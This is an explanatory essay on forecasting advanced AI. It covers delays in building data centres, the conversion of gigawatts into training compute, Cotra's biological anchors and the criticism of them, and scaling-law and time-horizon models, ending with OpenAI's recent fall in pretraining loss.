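Most of the delays came from difficulty getting electricity. In Northern Virginia, the wait for a grid connection has grown from two years to as many as seven, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. OpenAI's planned $20 billion site near the Georgia coast had problems with the utility, according to Skibell's *OpenAI forced to delay plans for $20B data center in Georgia* (2026). The Stargate site in Port Washington, Wisconsin, may miss its target date in the second half of 2027 because the state regulator has not approved the power lines and other equipment it needs, according to ServerNews' *Крупный ИИ ЦОД Oracle в Висконсине не хотят подключать к электросети* (2026), citing The Register.

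Several developers have tried to avoid the queue by building their own power plants, but the most efficient large gas turbines also take up to seven years to arrive. Crusoe, the developer of Abilene, bought smaller turbines derived from jet engines. It finished its first two buildings in a year, faster than any others that Cleanview has measured. Then problems with power and cooling equipment took the site offline for days during its first winter, and the next two buildings missed their March 2026 date. New Carlisle, which draws on the grid, reached 1 gigawatt months before Abilene. Two sites are too few to establish which method is faster, but building a power plant didn't guarantee speed.

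Meta put up the buildings at Prometheus before the power was ready. Twelve tents in the northern part of the site looked complete at the end of August but still needed power from gas plants. Epoch expects that half of them won't get it until mid-2028.

A private power plant also needs fuel and permits. In March 2026 New Mexico's Land Office blocked a pipeline that would have supplied the Stargate site there. ServerNews' *Четыре плана «Б» и все провальные* (2026), citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the possible delay at a year or two. In Texas, a freeze on state permits may push the final investment decision on a gas-powered site for Microsoft into 2027 (Stan, *Texas politics may delay Chevron data centre decision*, 2026). Local people can stop projects too. Lordstown, Ohio, which has a Stargate site, has banned further data centres, and the Michigan site has met local opposition.

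OpenAI and Oracle dropped an expansion of the Abilene data centre in March 2026 after financing talks failed. According to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed*, they also dropped it because power for the new buildings was about a year away, and Nvidia would be selling better chips by then. Microsoft took over the adjoining site, so the computing capacity may still be built, but for a different company.

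In June 2026, Microsoft announced that its Fairwater site in Wisconsin was "now fully operational ahead of schedule", according to w.media's *Microsoft’s US$ 3.3 billion Wisconsin data center goes live ahead of schedule* (2026). But Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* describes only one working building, which opened in April, and a second still under construction. The first building opened well before Microsoft's late-2026 target for the first phase, but a month later than Epoch had forecast.

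Epoch had also expected the whole Wisconsin site to be running by September 2027. Microsoft has since redesigned the later phase, and the estimate is now May 2028. The redesigned site would hold about 4.5 million H100 equivalents, ten times what it holds today. A site finished late can end up with more computing power than one finished early, because the developer can fill it with newer chips.

### Aschenbrenner's ladder of clusters

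Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known schedule for AI hardware in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected the largest training cluster, a set of chips that work together on one model, to grow about tenfold every two years.

| Year | Aschenbrenner's largest cluster | Largest sites now or under construction |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1 million H100 equivalents, 1 gigawatt, tens of billions of dollars | Colossus 2: 1.475 million, 1.2 gigawatts of IT power. Abilene: 1.02 million, 0.8 gigawatts, $31 billion |
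| 2028 | 10 million, 10 gigawatts, hundreds of billions of dollars | Fairwater Wisconsin, projected for May 2028: 4.5 million, 2.3 gigawatts of IT power, $86 billion |
| 2030 | 100 million, 100 gigawatts, over a trillion dollars | Nothing comparable |

He got the chips, power and cost for 2026 roughly right two years ahead, when the largest site held about 100,000 H100 equivalents. However, he was describing training clusters, and Epoch warns that the largest data centre isn't necessarily the largest cluster. Three companies share Colossus 2, so they may never have used the whole site for one model.

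Single sites look likely to fall short of Aschenbrenner's figures for 2028, by about half on chips and by more on power. A company could make up the difference by linking several sites. If OpenAI finished all seven Stargate sites by 2029, they would together hold around 20 million H100 equivalents, twice Aschenbrenner's figure for 2028. Companies have trained models across linked campuses, but not yet at the largest scale.

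Current construction is a poor guide to 2030. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* notes that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, so work on a site for 2030 might not start until 2028. The absence of a 100-gigawatt building site today is therefore weak evidence against Aschenbrenner's forecast of such a cluster by 2030. A stronger reason for doubt is that one such cluster would have five times as much computing capacity as the whole world had at the end of 2025.

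The trends also suggest that computing will grow faster than power, whereas he allowed about one kilowatt per H100 equivalent throughout. The record for computing doubles every seven months, but Epoch finds that the record for IT power doubles only every ten, because newer chips do more with each watt. If both trends continued for four more years, the largest site at the end of 2030 would have around 170 million H100 equivalents on about 35 gigawatts. It would cost about $1.3 trillion at Epoch's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Both trends cover only about two years, so this is an illustration, not a forecast.

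### From a gigawatt to a training run

To predict a date for advanced AI from a data centre's construction schedule, a forecaster first has to convert the data centre's power into an amount of training computation. That amount is the number of chips multiplied by their top speed, by utilisation (the fraction of that speed the training run achieves) and by the length of the run in seconds.

At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including a share of the cooling and other equipment, 1 gigawatt can power about 700,000 chips. Each H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, so a 100-day run on all of them at 40% utilisation comes to about 2.4 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP.

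A construction schedule gives only the site's power capacity, in this case one gigawatt. Suppose the company gives the training run between 25% and 100% of the site, achieves between 30% and 50% utilisation, and trains for between 60 and 180 days. The lowest combination gives 2.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and the highest 5.5 × 10<sup>27</sup>, about twenty times as much. The share of the site contributes a factor of four, the duration a factor of three, and utilisation a factor of less than two. The company decides the share and the duration after the building opens.

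The 1.4-kilowatt figure is a little low for older hardware. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* estimates 276,000 H100 equivalents on 340 megawatts of IT power, or 1.23 kilowatts each, at a site that also has some newer chips. Adding 20% to 50% for cooling and other overheads raises this to 1.5–1.8 kilowatts, so a gigawatt would support 540,000 to 680,000 H100 equivalents.

The chips' speed matters more. Epoch believes that most of the largest training runs now use 8-bit numbers, at which an H100's top speed is 1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, twice its 16-bit speed. In theory that doubles the result, but the real gain is probably smaller because it is harder to keep a chip busy at the higher speed. Newer chips raise the result further.

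| Chips in 1 gigawatt of facility power | H100 equivalents | 8-bit FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each | 0.7 million | 4.9 × 10<sup>27</sup> |
| The mix at Abilene | 0.85 million | 5.8 × 10<sup>27</sup> |
| The mix projected for Shackelford | 1.8 million | 1.2 × 10<sup>28</sup> |

The last row depends on chips that nobody had installed by July 2026, and Epoch lowered its projection for the site from 4.2 million to 3.6 million H100 equivalents between April and July. Allowing for both the number format and the newer chips widens the range from a factor of twenty to a factor of about a hundred. "A gigawatt of training" could therefore mean anything from about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP.

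### What will be trained there

A data centre's size is only loosely connected to the models trained there. OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.5, which it called its smartest model yet in April 2026, at Abilene. At the time of that announcement, only two of the site's eight buildings were running, with about 255,000 H100 equivalents. A forecast that expected no leading model from Abilene until the site reached 1 gigawatt would have been at least six months late.

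The company that uses a site can also change. In May 2026 Anthropic signed an agreement to use all the chips at Colossus 1, the Memphis data centre built by its competitor xAI. In 2025 a forecaster could reasonably have counted those chips towards xAI's next model. A tenant also doesn't have to use its chips for training. Epoch points out that a data centre can run many jobs in parallel, and some of those jobs involve answering customers' questions with existing models.

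Epoch projects that Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana will have about 3.7 million H100 equivalents at the start of 2028. Based on the past year's record, that is a reasonable date for the building, give or take several months, with delay more likely than an early finish. The date alone does not show which model Meta will train there, or whether Meta will use the site for training at all.

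## Forecasts based on the computing power of the brain

A forecaster who knows how much training a gigawatt site could do still needs to know how much training advanced AI requires before predicting when it will arrive. The oldest way to estimate that requirement is to start with how much computation the human brain does, since the brain is the only system known to have general intelligence.

### Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil

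The roboticist Hans Moravec began with the retina, because computer programs already did part of its job, such as detecting edges and movement. He estimated how fast a computer had to be to match the retina, then scaled the answer up to the size of the whole brain. The inventor Ray Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 1998 paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used Moravec's later figure as a lower limit and an estimate based on the number of neurons and synapses as an upper limit. All three then extended the trend in computer speed to predict when it would reach the brain's.

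| Forecast | Brain's speed, operations per second | When hardware would match it | When AI would |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10<sup>13</sup> | Supercomputer by 2010, $1,000 computer by 2030 | 2010 |
| Moravec, 1998–99 | 10<sup>14</sup> | Cheap computers in the 2020s | 2040 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> | Lower limit 2004–2008, upper limit 2015–2024 | Superintelligence by about 2033 |
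| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> | $1,000 computer around 2020 | 2029 |

Hardware mostly reached the predicted speeds on time. The fastest supercomputers passed 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second by 2002, 10<sup>14</sup> in 2005 and 10<sup>17</sup> in 2018, so Bostrom was right about both of his limits. By 2022 a $1,600 graphics card could perform more than 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, much as Moravec had expected. However, $1,000 still buys far less computing power than Kurzweil predicted.

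No general intelligence appeared when computers reached any of these thresholds. The supercomputers ran simulations of weather and nuclear weapons, because nobody had a program that would make them think. A machine as fast as a brain might be able to run a mind, but someone has to find the right program first, and the search could take vastly more computation than running the program.

Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 and Bostrom's of 2033 now look reasonable, which reflects slightly badly on the more careful work that followed. But this is weak evidence for their method, because Moravec used the same approach to predict 2010 and then 2040, as *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) recounts.

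### Cotra's anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate how much computing power the search would take. Her draft report grew out of discussions with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, though she warned readers not to treat it as their view. She was forecasting transformative AI, which she described in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) as AI that makes the economy grow about ten times as fast.

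Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020. Her main estimates multiply three numbers:

training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds of experience per example × number of examples

She set the first number at 10<sup>16</sup>, ten times her central estimate for the brain, because she expected human designs to be somewhat less efficient than biology. A neural network that large would have about 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. She inferred that it would need about 22 trillion training examples, based on how data needs had grown with size in existing models.

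Cotra was most uncertain about the middle number, the effective horizon length, which is how long a model has to act during training before there is evidence of whether it acted well. This is about a second for predicting the next word, but it might be years for learning a new profession. It differs from the time horizon in today's measurements, which is the length of task an AI can complete. With an effective horizon of 32 seconds, the product is 10<sup>16</sup> × 32 × 2.2 × 10<sup>13</sup>, or about 7 × 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP, which Cotra rounds to 10<sup>31</sup> in her full calculation.

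She considered three ranges of horizon and added three other anchors.

| Anchor | Basis | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Calculation in one brain from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Seconds to minutes per example | 10<sup>31</sup> | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, years per example | 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |
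| Neural network, medium horizon | Minutes to days per example | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Hours to decades per example | 10<sup>38</sup> | 15% |
| Evolution | Calculation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | Not estimated | 10% |

The evolution figure is cruder than it looks in the table. Cotra assumed that about 10<sup>21</sup> creatures were alive at any moment, each with a tiny worm's nervous system performing 10,000 FLOP per second. Together they would perform 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP per second, or about 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP over roughly 10<sup>16</sup> seconds.

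The lifetime anchor began much lower, at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which is what a brain doing 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second performs in a billion seconds. That is only about ten times what DeepMind had used for AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. Cotra raised this a thousandfold, partly because AI needs far more examples than a child does. She then ruled out amounts no larger than AlphaStar's and gave less weight to those up to 10<sup>27</sup>, because some company would already have built such a profitable system if so little computation were enough. That adjustment moved the median to 10<sup>28</sup>.

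The highest median is 10^13 times the lowest. Cotra openly acknowledged that the weights are her own judgements. She gave an 80% chance that the long-horizon amount or less would be enough, but could see how someone else might say one in three. David Roodman, who reviewed a draft, mainly criticised this "ecumenical" approach in *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*.

### From FLOP to a date

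Cotra next asked when somebody could afford each amount of computation. She assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that spending would then double about every two years, up to 1% of the largest economy's output. She estimated that a dollar bought 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP in 2020 and expected that figure to double every 2.5 years. She also expected better algorithms to halve the computation needed about every 2.5 years, though more slowly for the anchors that required the least computation, and she capped the total gain.

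A simplified calculation for the medium-horizon anchor shows how the three trends combine. In 2025, $1 billion would buy 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Algorithmic progress would have cut the requirement to 7.5 × 10<sup>33</sup> FLOP, about 19 million times what the budget would buy. Closing that gap takes 24 doublings, and the trends together provide 1.3 a year, so the budget would cover the requirement around 2044.

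The same arithmetic puts the lifetime anchor in about 2027 and the short-horizon anchor in about 2035. The long-horizon anchor comes no earlier than the late 2050s, because spending would have reached its limit by then, and the evolution anchor no earlier than the last third of the century. The full model uses a wide range of values for each anchor and counts the final 10% as no transformative AI this century. It gives a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. The 80% interval therefore runs from 2031 to after 2100.

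These dates estimate when training becomes affordable, and Cotra used them as a stand-in for when the system would arrive. But a developer could be ready to pay for training and still not know how to build the system, or could find a cheaper way to build it before then.

Modest changes to the weights have little effect on the median date. The running total of the weights, counted from the top of the table, reaches 50% in the medium-horizon row. If a sceptic of long horizons moved 15 percentage points from that row to the short-horizon row, the total would reach 50% at the top edge of the medium-horizon row, between 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> and 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> FLOP. At Cotra's rates, each tenfold increase takes about two and a half years, so the median would come perhaps one to three years earlier. Relying on only one of the extreme anchors would shift it by decades.

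### How the forecast fared

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, revisited the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He thinks Cotra was right about the hard parts, above all that progress would come from scaling up existing methods, but badly wrong about one input, the growth rate of effective compute. By the figures he cites, her assumptions implied 3.6-fold growth a year, whereas Epoch AI's later data show 10.7-fold. She was close on spending and chip prices. Most of the error was in algorithms, which she expected to improve by about 30% a year but which improved by about 200%.

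Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component of her forecast. She relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not optimise for it directly. Progress at the frontier turned out to be faster than in the study.

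Before the outcome was known, *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* objected that she used single values for hardware prices, spending and algorithms, so uncertainty about them did not widen her final distribution. That criticism has held up well. It also called her hardware forecast too optimistic, but a less optimistic one would have made her median later and its error larger.

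A reader replying to Astral Codex Ten doubted that one input explains the miss, pointing out that when Cotra shortened her own timelines, she gave about five reasons, none of which was simply faster algorithmic progress. Her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, from 2022, moved her median from about 2050 to 2040 and her probability by 2036 from 15% to 35%. The most important reason was that she had previously pictured an AI that could do almost all remote work, especially science, but now thought that automating most of AI research would be enough, since the resulting systems could soon do the rest. That also made short horizons more plausible, because code gives quick feedback. She had also underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computation a dollar bought in 2020.

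Both accounts can be right, because Cotra's revisions mostly reduced the amount of training required, while Epoch's data concern how fast companies were approaching that amount. Correcting either error brings the date forward.

Cotra's recent forecasts are for narrower milestones. In January 2026, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she gave a 10% chance that AI could do nearly all AI research by the end of the year and a 5% chance that it would beat the top human experts in every field. By August, in *Hurtling through 2026*, she judged that AI was passing her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, though she did not think this should automatically raise the odds of the extreme ones. Her latest recorded median seems to be early 2030, for the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human researchers than its AI ones. That date comes second-hand from *AIs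 Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines*, a summary of a Redwood Research post. The milestone is also easier than the one she had forecast for around 2050, so the twenty-year difference is not entirely due to a change of mind.

### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the method in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He observed that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. Evolution and engineers build things differently, so the resources one design uses are a very poor guide to what another will need. Yudkowsky also expected new methods to make the calculation irrelevant, and expected AI sooner than Cotra did. He was reluctant to give dates, though he offered the economist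 Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, not entirely seriously.

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism was aimed at assumptions Cotra had explicitly not made. She did not claim that developers would build AI by training a brain-sized network in the way her formula described. Karnofsky developed the point in the Cold Takes post *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, where he argued that the anchors are useful for limiting the range of reasonable dates. On this view, if a company could eventually afford even a crude search on the scale of evolution, it is hard to be confident that transformative AI will not come this century.

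Later evidence supports Yudkowsky's point about design. In August 2026 Cotra put a ten-year-old's brain at about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second and a leading AI model at perhaps 4 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP per token, a token being a word or part of one. At ten tokens a second, the model does 1/250 as much computation as the child's brain, and 1/2,500 as much as Cotra assumed in 2020 for a transformative system. Models of this kind are already proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. The comparison shows that the brain's computing power was a poor guide to what useful AI would require, but it doesn't establish what a fully general system needs, because these models are still worse than people at many other tasks.

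Yudkowsky's stronger claim, that such estimates could never be informative, has held up less well. In *Bio Anchors*, Alexander paraphrases him as predicting that two years before the end of the world someone will publish a biological estimate that puts AGI 30 years away. But Cotra's kind of model does not always give 30 years. Tom Davidson, another Open Philanthropy researcher, built a version in 2023 that gave a median of 2043, and Alexander reports that the same model gives 2030 when Epoch's measured growth rates replace the old assumptions. No new method has overtaken the scaling of neural networks so far, either. Yudkowsky's broader argument, that AI would come before 2050 whether scaling succeeded quickly or somebody found something better, looks sound.

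Karnofsky's defence still holds as an argument against dismissing transformative AI this century. It is weaker for early dates, because Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance of transformative AI arriving as soon as today's typical median forecast. The anchors also span a very wide range. A 100-day run on a gigawatt of current chips would perform around 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, close to the lifetime anchor. If algorithmic efficiency has tripled every year for six years, that run would be equivalent to nearly 4 × 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP with 2020 methods, approaching the short-horizon anchor. A forecaster who trusts the anchors should therefore think that transformative AI could come very soon, but also that it could take another ten orders of magnitude of computation, enough to reach the evolution anchor. That increase would take a decade at recent rates of growth and much longer at the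 rates Cotra originally assumed.

### What later models kept

Davidson's model and GATE, a later model from Epoch AI, use Cotra's method to estimate how much training AGI would need. They add a feedback loop she had left out, in which AI does part of the research on algorithms and chips and so speeds up its own development. The AI Futures Project's models also include such a loop and measure progress in effective compute, but they estimate how much effective compute is needed mainly from what recent AI systems can do, and much less from the brain.

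Forecasts from models based on computing power now mostly centre on the 2030s, according to Sarma and colleagues. They want outsiders to challenge the models' assumptions and compare the predictions with events, as scientists do with climate models. Cotra's model is one of the few old enough for anyone to have done this properly.

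## Whether more computing power brings capability on schedule

Forecasts like Cotra's assume that each increase in compute brings AI closer to the milestone. The main evidence for this comes from patterns called scaling laws, which describe how a language model's prediction errors shrink as developers train it with more compute. Scaling laws are fairly reliable for predicting those errors, but much less reliable for predicting what the model will be able to do.

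### What prediction error measures

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, explains that loss falls along a power law as developers increase the size of the model, the amount of data and the compute. In simplified form:

loss = floor + k / compute<sup>α</sup>

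The floor is the loss from the part of the text that no model could predict, and k and α are constants that researchers estimate from earlier runs. Each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the remaining loss above the floor, so each successive gain is smaller and costs more.

In November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the loss (also called log-perplexity) of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on the company's own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, and OpenAI's models started producing groundbreaking mathematics at around 0.76. If these figures use natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%, GPT-4 about 40%, and a model with a loss of 0.76 about 47%.

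Nobody could have predicted from those percentages that one model would chat fluently and another would solve open problems. Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. Someone who predicted OpenAI's next loss to two decimal places still might not know whether the model would be an Automated Coder.

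Models can also improve a great deal while their loss stays the same. After pretraining, companies use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says loss can forecast how strong a model is after pretraining but does not depend on this later stage. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and co-wrote one of the first papers on scaling laws. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models on Anthropic's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

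| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning.

Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training compute, and many used far less. A gigawatt of H100s running at 40% utilisation with 8-bit numbers could perform that many operations in about two days. As with OpenAI at Abilene, the size of Anthropic's data centres was a poor guide to how much compute it used to train its models.

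### A model in which capability follows compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, leave loss out and link compute directly to what AI can do. They measure capability by METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. Their model has two equations. The first is:

Y = F(A × C)

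Y is the time horizon at 50% success, C is training compute, and A is the efficiency of the algorithms, so A × C is effective compute. F is some function that turns effective compute into a time horizon. The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A<sup>1−β</sup> × E<sup>λ</sup>

E is the compute a company spends on experiments, and β and λ are positive constants. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E<sup>λ</sup> / A<sup>β</sup>. More experimental compute raises this rate, while better algorithms lower it because the easier ideas have already been found. Growth can be steady only if E<sup>λ</sup> and A<sup>β</sup> grow at the same rate, so algorithms end up growing at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute.

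Putting the equations together gives:

growth of Y = s × (growth of C + λ/β × growth of E)

Here s is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues estimate it at about 0.45, so ten times the training compute would make the time horizon nearly three times as long. If training and experiments each take a constant share of a company's research compute, both grow at the same rate as the total. Because time horizon and compute each grew at a steady rate from 2019 to 2025, s must have been constant. The growth rate of the time horizon is then proportional to the growth rate of compute. If the growth rate of compute halves, a time horizon that was doubling every seven months will double every fourteen.

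The result depends on the second equation, which includes compute for experiments but no human or AI researchers. Whitfill and colleagues call this assumption contestable. It rules out what they call a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own software so quickly that progress accelerates without more hardware. When they added human researchers, halving compute growth cut growth in time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

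That variant is less reassuring than it looks, because it assumes a research staff that grows 1.6-fold a year, as OpenAI's has, and gives labour two-thirds of the weight in algorithmic research. If AI agents expanded the effective staff tenfold a year, the same equation implies the agents would contribute nearly as much to progress as all the growth in compute. Whitfill has since worked on this feedback with Tom Cunningham of METR in a July 2026 piece, which METR's *Notes* lists as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

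Whitfill and colleagues tested the first equation on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family use nearly the same algorithms and differ only in compute, so the logarithm of time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, at the same slope in both families. A single slope explained most of the variation across 30 data points, with an R-squared of 0.906, where 1 is a perfect fit. The trend flattened at the top, perhaps because Meta trained its largest Llama model on the same amount of text as the smaller ones, which wastes compute. Adjusting for this raised R-squared to 0.949.

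The fit is good, but it comes from two model families, and the researchers inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks. They don't consider it decisive. The comparison also tests only the effect of training compute. The forecast depends just as much on whether experiments limit the invention of algorithms, and no comparison within a model family can show that.

The projections use OpenAI's spending forecasts to 2030, reported by The Information, and assume that spending then keeps growing at the rate of the forecasts' final year. On this path, compute grows at about its old rate until around 2028 and then more slowly. AI that completes one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that completes them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than the old trend suggests. The delay is longer at 80% reliability because AI can do only shorter tasks that reliably,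 so more of the progress it needs comes after compute growth has slowed.

Whitfill and colleagues describe this scenario as mainly illustrative, and it is sensitive to its assumptions. In one check, they assumed diminishing returns to compute, which fits the Llama and Qwen data slightly better, and the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven.

Later evidence also goes against their premise of steady growth. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024 and that METR's time horizon began growing 40% faster that October. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, three of four measures sped up around the time companies introduced reasoning models. The exception was a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. If capability sped up while a company's compute kept growing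 at the same rate, the ratio between them changed, and a forecast that fixes the ratio at its 2018–2025 average will predict a given capability too late.

### The sudden fall in OpenAI's loss

OpenAI's loss record shows a much sharper change. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, where Cotra now works, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

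Standard scaling laws suggest that if compute grows at a constant rate, the loss above the floor shrinks by the same percentage every year, so the yearly fall gets smaller. For the fall to become seven times as steep, OpenAI's effective compute must have started growing much faster, unless the measurements are flawed.

OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. It says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

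gw (2026), a commenter on LessWrong, points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Then, in about March 2026, just where the line bends, a model codenamed Spud appeared. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI applied a backlog of ordinary human research to a stock of chips that it had not been using for pretraining. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks it is the explanation that others would have to improve on.

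Independent evidence supports the idea of a backlog. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that GPT-5, released in 2025, used less pretraining compute than its predecessor. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the newsletter that a run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, the size expected from the earlier trend, would probably have tied up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, and that this would have been "pretty irresponsible" because the company also needed chips for experiments and customers. OpenAI therefore had a good reason to wait, and by 2026 it had far more chips.

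Part of the bend may come from the measurement. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the curve's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested its models on a small amount of text. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into tokens, and it may not have corrected for that. This could distort the flat part of the curve, but the change happened too early to have caused the bend in 2026.

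If the models suddenly got so much better at prediction, it is odd that their scores on the capabilities indexes did not also start rising faster. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a possible explanation that METR published on 5 December. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, such as long written reasoning, and that loss doesn't measure this skill. METR says the research note had less review than its usual reports.

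The backlog seems the most likely main cause, because OpenAI's account and the public history both support this. AI's own contribution is probably real but still small at OpenAI. Anthropic may be different, since Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the reason for faster progress there.

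The cause matters because a backlog runs out, while help from AI would increase as the models improve. The table shows how long it would take, at three speeds, for the loss to fall from 0.76 to 0.70, the level at which OpenAI expects new abilities.

| Yearly fall in loss | Where the speed comes from | Time from 0.76 to 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.022 | The trend from 2022 to early 2026 | 2.7 years |
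| About 0.045 | The average from GPT-4 to the model at 0.76 | 1.3 years |
| 0.156 | The trend since February 2026 | Under 5 months |

If the 2026 jump was a backlog of delayed gains, the average in the middle row is the best guide, because it spreads those gains over the years in which researchers made them. The fastest trend covers less than a year and only a few models. OpenAI has an internal model with a lower loss than any it has released, so it may already be part of the way to 0.70.

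### How fast compute can grow before 2030

According to Epoch AI, training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* reports that figure and Epoch's breakdown of the growth since 2018, in which companies each year used about 1.7 times as many chips per cluster as the year before, ran them for 1.5 times as long, and had chips that were 1.4 times as fast.

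Training runs cannot keep getting longer for many more years. At 1.5-fold a year, a 100-day run becomes a 500-day run in four years, and its methods would be badly out of date by the time it finished. More chips would have to make up the difference, but the world's supply is growing more slowly than fivefold a year. Epoch estimates that the total computing speed of all AI chips sold so far rose 2.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Suppose a company's training run uses 5% of those chips today. If runs stopped getting longer while training compute kept growing fivefold a year and chip supply 2.6-fold, the company would need about two-thirds of the world's chips in four years.

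The same Epoch analysis found that capacity for running AI agents grew faster, by a factor of 4.6, because new chips have better memory and connections. Epoch expects this growth to slow. Moving from Nvidia's H200 chip to its GB300 multiplied this capacity by eight, but the next step should multiply it by only about 2.2.

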